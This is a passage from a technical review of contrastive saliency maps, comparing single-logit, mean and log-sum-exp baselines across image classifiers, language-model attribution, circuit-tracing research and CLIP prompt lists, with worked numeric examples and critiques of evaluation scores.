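which should rise if the map has found the evidence for the top class. They used only pictures on which the second class had a probability above 0.1. The table gives the averages for Grad-CAM.

| Dataset | Classes | Whole picture | Single-logit map | Log-sum-exp map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 0.693 | 0.792 | 0.862 |
| Food | 101 | 0.714 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
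| Flowers | 102 | 0.715 | 0.796 | 0.870 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.721 | 0.810 | 0.899 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |

The log-sum-exp map does better on every dataset, and its advantage is larger for the second class. On the bird pictures, the second class started with a relative probability of 0.290. This rose to 0.406 with the positive regions of the class's single-logit map and to 0.776 with those of its log-sum-exp map, which made the second class more probable than the first. On the other four datasets, the single-logit regions also reversed the order, though by a smaller margin.

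A single-logit map can do badly in this test. For one picture, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. When only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the albatross stayed sharp, the albatross's probability fell below 0.05. Most of the bird supports both species, but it supports the fulmar more. When the regions that the log-sum-exp map marked as positive stayed sharp instead, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835.

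The advantage of the log-sum-exp map is 0.07 to 0.08 on the three datasets with about 100 classes and 0.09 on the two with about 200. This slight increase with the number of classes does not appear with linear approximation, a method that multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient. With that method, the advantage is largest on the flowers, at 0.09, and only 0.06 on the cars. The five datasets also cover different subjects, so the effect of the number of classes cannot be separated from the effect of how similar the classes are.

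Eriksson and colleagues closely reproduced the bird results, even though the original paper provided neither code nor training details. Their Grad-CAM figures for the top class, given earlier, are within 0.02 of those in the table. They also ruled out the explanation that one map does better because its positive area is larger, which leaves more of the picture visible. When they blurred equal numbers of pixels for both maps, the results changed little.

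The difference maps did not look like the original heatmaps, but the positive regions of the two maps did about equally well on pictures with one dominant class.

### Scores that favour one of the maps

Eriksson and colleagues point out that Wang and Wang judge every result by class probability, so a map made from the probability should outperform one made from the logit. This bias is especially direct in the blurring test, because the relative probability of two classes depends only on y_1 − y_2, and when a picture has two strong candidates, the log-sum-exp baseline gives most of the weight on rival classes to the second candidate.

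In the earlier example with three regions, the target's map has the values 10, 6 and 4, and its strong rival's map has 8, 7 and 3. Their difference is 2, −1 and 1. All three regions are positive in the single-logit map, but only the first and last are positive in the difference map. We assume that a removed region adds nothing to either logit.

| Regions kept | Target logit | Gap to the rival |
|---|---|---|
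| Positive in the single-logit map | 20 | 2 |
| Positive in the difference map | 14 | 3 |

Each map is the best possible one for its own score, because no selection of regions can give a target logit above 20 or a gap wider than 3. In a real network, the blurred regions still contribute something, and VGG-16 has nonlinear layers after its feature maps. The result is therefore not certain in advance, but the bias is in the same direction.

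Finer-CAM's relative confidence drop has this bias too, because it measures the target's lead over its most similar class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose several other scores for contrastive maps. They argue that "Why Husky?", "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and questions about groups, such as "Why dog?", each need a different test. To test a comparison between two classes, they black out the most salient pixels in steps from 10% to 90% and track the difference between the two probabilities.

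Elisha and colleagues adapted each saliency method to compare classes A and B by using the difference y_A − y_B. They then compared contrastive Grad-CAM with contrastive versions of other methods, such as integrated gradients. They did not test ordinary maps on the same contrastive score, so the results don't show whether subtraction helps.

When they compare a class with a group, they subtract the sum of the group's logits instead of the average, so a shift common to all the logits no longer cancels. They find lower scores for these comparisons than for comparisons with a single class, and suggest that a class may be harder to distinguish from a whole group. But the two scores use different formulas, and using the sum may also have made the maps worse.

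Other benchmarks favour the single-logit map. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced computer-generated birds for testing explanations. One of its scores, correctness, checks whether the body parts that a map ranks as important are those whose removal matters most. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), the score measures this by how far the target logit falls when each part is removed. A part that raises every class's logit equally would rank high, even though removing it would not change the prediction.

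The choice of score does not always determine whether logits or probabilities are better to explain. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, each family of methods worked better with the same one of the two, whichever the benchmark used for scoring.

### Tests with a known answer

The FunnyBirds dataset could provide a fairer comparison. According to *OMENN* (2024), it has 50 classes of bird, each with a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail chosen from 26 parts. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce a kind of picture that is new to the network.

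If two of the species differed only in their beaks, a network that reliably told them apart would have to use the beak. We would then know the correct answer to "why this species rather than that one?" without using any probability or logit. The benchmark's contrastivity score already measures whether maps for different classes highlight the parts specific to each class.

Its completeness score measures whether a map includes enough parts to identify the class, and these may include parts that other species share. A max map that showed only the beak could score well on contrastivity and badly on completeness. *ConEx* (2026) describes the overall score as the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity, so it mixes two things a map might explain, which parts identify the class and which parts distinguish it from other classes. Reporting the three scores separately for single-logit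 and difference maps would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes another score, which does not involve changes in probability. It measures how similar a method's maps are for the most and least likely classes, on the assumption that they should be very different. Difference maps have an advantage on this score too. When the network is confident, the log-sum-exp baseline for the least likely class gives almost all the weight to the predicted class, so the predicted class's map is added in its own difference map and subtracted in the least likely class's. If all the single-logit maps were unrelated and equally strong, and one rival took all the weight in each comparison, subtraction would change the correlation from 0 to −0.5, improving the score without adding any evidence about the network.

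The user study by Xie and colleagues avoids these problems because people had to match maps to labels and no formula related the maps to the score. It is the best evidence so far that contrastive maps help people distinguish similar classes. It does not show whether contrastive maps better explain why a class has a high score, or whether they help people spot a network's mistakes.

### Networks tuned to give misleading maps

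Piland and colleagues also tested how well the maps resist manipulation, using ImageNet networks tuned to give misleading Grad-CAM maps while keeping their predictions. The tuning changed the Grad-CAM maps by a mean squared error of 0.102 on DenseNet, 0.232 on ResNet, 0.255 on Inception and 0.111 on ConvNeXt. It changed the mean difference maps by 0.046, 0.057, 0.040 and 0.115, respectively. The difference maps probably changed less on the first three networks because a shift shared by all the logits cancels in a difference map. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that such a shift can alter a single-logit map without affecting any probability.

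This cannot be the whole explanation, because a common shift also cancels with the max baseline, yet the max map changed by 0.120 on DenseNet, more than the Grad-CAM map did. The tuning must also have changed the differences between classes, and it may have changed which rival was strongest. The mean map is less sensitive to such changes because it averages over 999 rivals, but it gave no protection on ConvNeXt.

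Piland and colleagues instead say that difference maps are robust because inflating a single logit leaves the gaps between logits unchanged. This is incorrect, because the gaps all stay the same only when every logit changes by the same amount.

On an ordinary network, the mean map is nearly identical to Grad-CAM, so it doesn't explain the decision better, even though it resists tampering. But this similarity makes it useful for checking a network from an unknown source. If the two maps clearly differ, the network's logits have a component that all classes share. Tampering can cause this, but so can training with AdamW.

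## Very large label sets: language models and text-prompted classifiers

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Training with Adam can give its class weight vectors, called unembedding vectors, a large shared component. Subtracting the mean logit can therefore noticeably change its saliency maps, even though it barely changes those of ordinary ImageNet networks. A language model's maps score each word of the input instead of each pixel.

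### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies pairwise contrast to language models. In its main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary input × gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't favour "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

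To get these maps, they replace the model's output for the target token with the difference y_t − y_f, where f is a rival token that the user picks, and apply three methods to it. Two methods use the gradient of the difference with respect to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. One adds up the gradient's absolute values, and the other takes the gradient's dot product with the embedding. The third method, erasure, sets the embedding to zero and measures how far the difference falls. All the rival weight is on one token, so the rest of the vocabulary has no effect.

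Yin and Neubig argue that language models need contrastive explanations because their output space is so large, though their reasoning depends more on the variety of the output space than on its size. Choosing a word involves its part of speech, grammatical number, tense and meaning, and a single map mixes the evidence for all of them. They also compared frequent target words with 10,000 rivals each and grouped the rivals whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another mostly of nationalities and places. Many of the 10,000 comparisons are therefore near-repeats. But the grouping algorithm returns a preset number of groups, so we can't use the result to count the kinds of comparison.

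In another test, grammar determined which input word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps generally matched such evidence better than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. This test doesn't use a logit or a probability as its score, but it supplies the right rival word in advance.

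Yin and Neubig also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the start of a sentence, two possible next words and, in most cases, an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so knowing the correct word did not help them guess. The students gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each condition.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
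|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Input × gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Input × gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 answers out of 800. Yin and Neubig report this gain as statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. But a plain comparison of two groups of 800 answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the evidence is weak. The task also suited a pairwise contrast, because the students chose between two words.

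### Text classifiers with few classes

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues found much smaller differences between ordinary and contrastive explanations. They fine-tuned the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, to classify English texts.

On two sentiment tasks with the labels positive and negative, the two kinds of explanation had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, an explanation of one logit already measures the evidence against the other class. The way the weights are trained supports this, because the loss gradients for the two weight vectors are exact opposites. Even Adam therefore moves the vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so no shared component builds up.

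The other two tasks were to sort biographies into five medical professions and articles about animals into eight biological classes. The table gives the rank correlation between ordinary and contrastive explanations, averaged over the three sizes of each model.

| Model | 5 professions | 8 animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The explanations differed no more with eight classes than with five, and their correlations depended more on the model than on the task. T5, the only one of the three models without a classification layer, had the lowest correlations. It writes its answer as text, so it computes a logit for each of the about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A component shared by the token vectors could explain the low correlations, but T5 also differs from the other models in its architecture and training.

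As with Eriksson and colleagues' image classifiers, confidence mattered. The two explanations were more alike when the gap between the two highest class probabilities was larger, especially for RoBERTa.

Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained a label in 100 of the biographies. People marked eight words on average when asked why someone was described as, for example, a surgeon, and four when asked why a surgeon rather than a physician. In one biography they dropped "medical degree" for the second question, since it fits both professions. Agreement between the two sets of markings was about as high as agreement within each set, and the model's ordinary and contrastive explanations matched the human markings about equally well. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

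For each text, this comparison kept only as many of the model's top words as people had marked, so it could not measure whether one explanation was more selective than another, even though selectivity was the clearest difference between the two sets of human markings. Eberle and colleagues also point out that a dentist and a psychologist are very different, and that hundreds of closely related labels could give other results. They expect contrast to be more useful for models that generate text.

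### What a logit difference measures in circuit research

Circuit researchers try to find the parts of a language model that produce a certain behaviour. A typical test prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna", and the researchers measure the logit difference y_Anna − y_Tom. *Conversations* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called patching. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version with key details swapped, copy internal activations from the first run into the second, and record how the logit difference changes.

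Unlike a single logit, the difference between the Anna and Tom logits does not change when all logits shift equally, or when evidence raises the logits of all names equally. It also equals log(p_Anna/p_Tom), which keeps growing when p_Anna is already close to 1.

This cancellation also hides any part of the model that raises both logits equally. A part that detects that a name should come next does this and gets a score of zero, although the model might not produce a name without it. The difference also ignores every other token. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Anna", 7 for "Tom" and 5 for "the", and all other tokens have negligible probability. "Anna" then has a probability of 0.95. If damage to one part of the model raises the logit of "the" to 15, the probability of "Anna" falls to 0.007, but the logit difference is still 3.

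*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the same measure to study mistakes, by explaining the logit of the wrong token minus that of a plausible alternative. The subtraction is meant to remove computation unrelated to the failure, but it can also hide an error in the computation that both tokens share. For example, if a model treats a request for a date as a request for a price, comparing two prices will not reveal the error.

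*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports another failure: a method that explains plain logits misses parts of the model that suppress an answer, such as attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name. The paper attributes this to explaining the logit instead of the probability. That cannot be the whole reason, because an exact breakdown of the logit would give such a head a negative value.

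### Subtracting the mean logit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through a model. The method replaces some of the model's internal layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once and many of which people can interpret. It holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another, or on a logit, is linear. The graph ends in output nodes for the most probable next tokens. It includes enough of these to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, and fewer than three are usually enough.

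*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses such graphs to study whether language models plan words ahead, describes how an output node begins. It starts from the token's unembedding vector u_t minus the average unembedding vector ū. If a feature has activation a and writes the vector d to the model's final layer, its direct effect on the node is

a · d · (u_t − ū).

This is the mean baseline, apart from a negligible change of scale.

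Subtracting the average logit from the target logit can change how the features rank. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the target logit and 4 to the average, while another adds 2 to the target and nothing to the average. The first feature has the larger effect on the target logit (5 against 2) but the smaller effect on the difference (1 against 2).

According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), GPT-2's raw target logit is around −100, and most of this is an arbitrary offset shared by all the logits. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the explained score over the input words, so explaining the raw logit would mostly distribute the offset. The paper therefore explains the logit minus the vocabulary mean or, where there is a natural second answer, the difference between two logits.

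Subtracting the mean logit removes what a token shares with the whole vocabulary but very little of what it shares with its close rivals. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the logits of 500 verbs ending in "-ing", including "barking". In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this raises the mean by 0.05, so subtracting it leaves the feature an effect of 4.95 on "barking". If the other 499 verbs have nearly all the remaining probability, the log-sum-exp baseline reduces the effect to almost zero. A graph with the mean baseline would therefore mainly show why the model expects an "-ing" verb. Adding unrelated tokens to the vocabulary would make the mean remove even less of this effect.

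Subtracting the effects on one output node from those on another gives an exact pairwise contrast, because ū cancels, but both tokens must be in the graph. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" at a probability of 0.992. Because that token alone covers more than 95% of the probability, the graph needs no node for a rival. The *circuit-tracer* software library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can instead start a graph from the difference between two logits.

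Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs show only active features. No choice of baseline will therefore reveal the inactive ones, even when they matter. When a model makes up an answer, for example, the key event may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive.

### Does the choice of target change the result?

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared the logit, log-probability and probability of the same predicted token as attribution targets. Nguyen used 120 factual questions and applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

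| Targets compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Log-probability and probability have the lowest agreement, although their gradients are parallel at every point. As noted earlier, parallel gradients do not guarantee the same ranking with integrated gradients.

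Numerical error may also contribute to the disagreement. The attributions should add up to the change in the explained score, but in a separate test on 60 of the questions, the median error was 47% even with 200 steps. Nguyen traces much of this error to the model switching between sub-networks along the path. The correlations therefore don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the rival tokens.

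*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains an attribution method with three losses and finds that a logit difference generally works better than cross-entropy or "soft accuracy", which is the logit difference passed through a sigmoid. Soft accuracy uses the same rivals as the logit difference, so any gap between the two must come from the sigmoid, perhaps because it saturates. The paper's standard evaluation also uses a logit difference, which favours the matching loss.

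The gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p_t. Rescaling removes this factor from the map of a single token, but not from an explanation of a whole passage, which sums over tokens with different probabilities. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, explains the summed log-probability of many response tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a factor 50 times as large as one with 0.99. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about methods that trace a model's output to its training data, and offers the log-odds as a way to preserve the signal from confidently predicted tokens.

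### When the user writes the list of classes

In a text-prompted classifier such as CLIP, the class weight vectors come from the user's prompts. Adding or removing a prompt leaves the network and the other scores unchanged but can change a difference map.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, explain the match between one picture and one text, so their maps do not depend on any other prompts. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) uses a method called CLIP Surgery, in which the map for each prompt depends on the others. It found that CLIP's maps often highlight irrelevant places, and traced this to features that many classes share. At each position in the picture, CLIP Surgery multiplies the image features by each prompt's text features, feature by feature. It then subtracts the average of these products over the prompts, and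 sums over the features to get the map for each prompt.

If all prompts count equally, CLIP Surgery's subtraction is the same as the mean baseline. But CLIP Surgery gives extra weight to classes that the picture clearly contains, which moves it some way towards log-sum-exp. At any one position it subtracts the same amount from every class, so the classes keep the same ranking there.

An example shows how the mean depends on the list. Suppose a patch of wall scores 9 for every prompt. The animal's body scores 8 for "tabby" and "lynx" and 5 for every other prompt. Its collar scores 7 for "tabby" and 5 for every other prompt. The table gives the rescaled tabby map with the mean baseline.

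| Prompts besides "tabby" | Wall, body, collar |
|---|---|
| None (single-logit map) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Lynx | (0, 0, 1) |
| Lynx, teapot | (0, 0.75, 1) |
| Lynx and 98 unrelated objects | (0, 1, 0.67) |
| Nine wordings of "lynx", and teapot | (0, 0.15, 1) |

Subtracting the logit of any rival prompt removes the wall from the saliency map, but the choice of rivals determines whether the body or the collar stands out. Adding unrelated prompts makes the body more prominent again. Adding several rewordings of one rival makes the body less prominent, because the mean counts each wording as a separate class.

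CLIP Surgery can subtract the features of an empty text when there is no list of classes to average over. If the empty text scored 9 on the wall and 5 elsewhere, the map would be (0, 1, 0.67) regardless of what other prompts the user wrote.

*The Solution for the 5th GCAIAC Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension Challenge* (2024) describes similar problems in a related task, finding the part of a picture that a phrase refers to. An earlier method subtracted the scores of other texts to remove noise. It needed many texts, and those too close in meaning to the target could make the results worse.

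The log-sum-exp baseline would be less sensitive to padding the list. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before the softmax. If an unrelated prompt's cosine is 0.1 below that of "lynx", its rival weight is therefore exp(−10) times that of "lynx", and 98 such prompts together get less than 0.5% of the weight. Adding rewordings of "lynx" would only divide its weight among the versions. The map would therefore highlight the collar for every list in the table that includes "lynx". But if the user listed only unrelated objects, the body would be the brightest region with either baseline.
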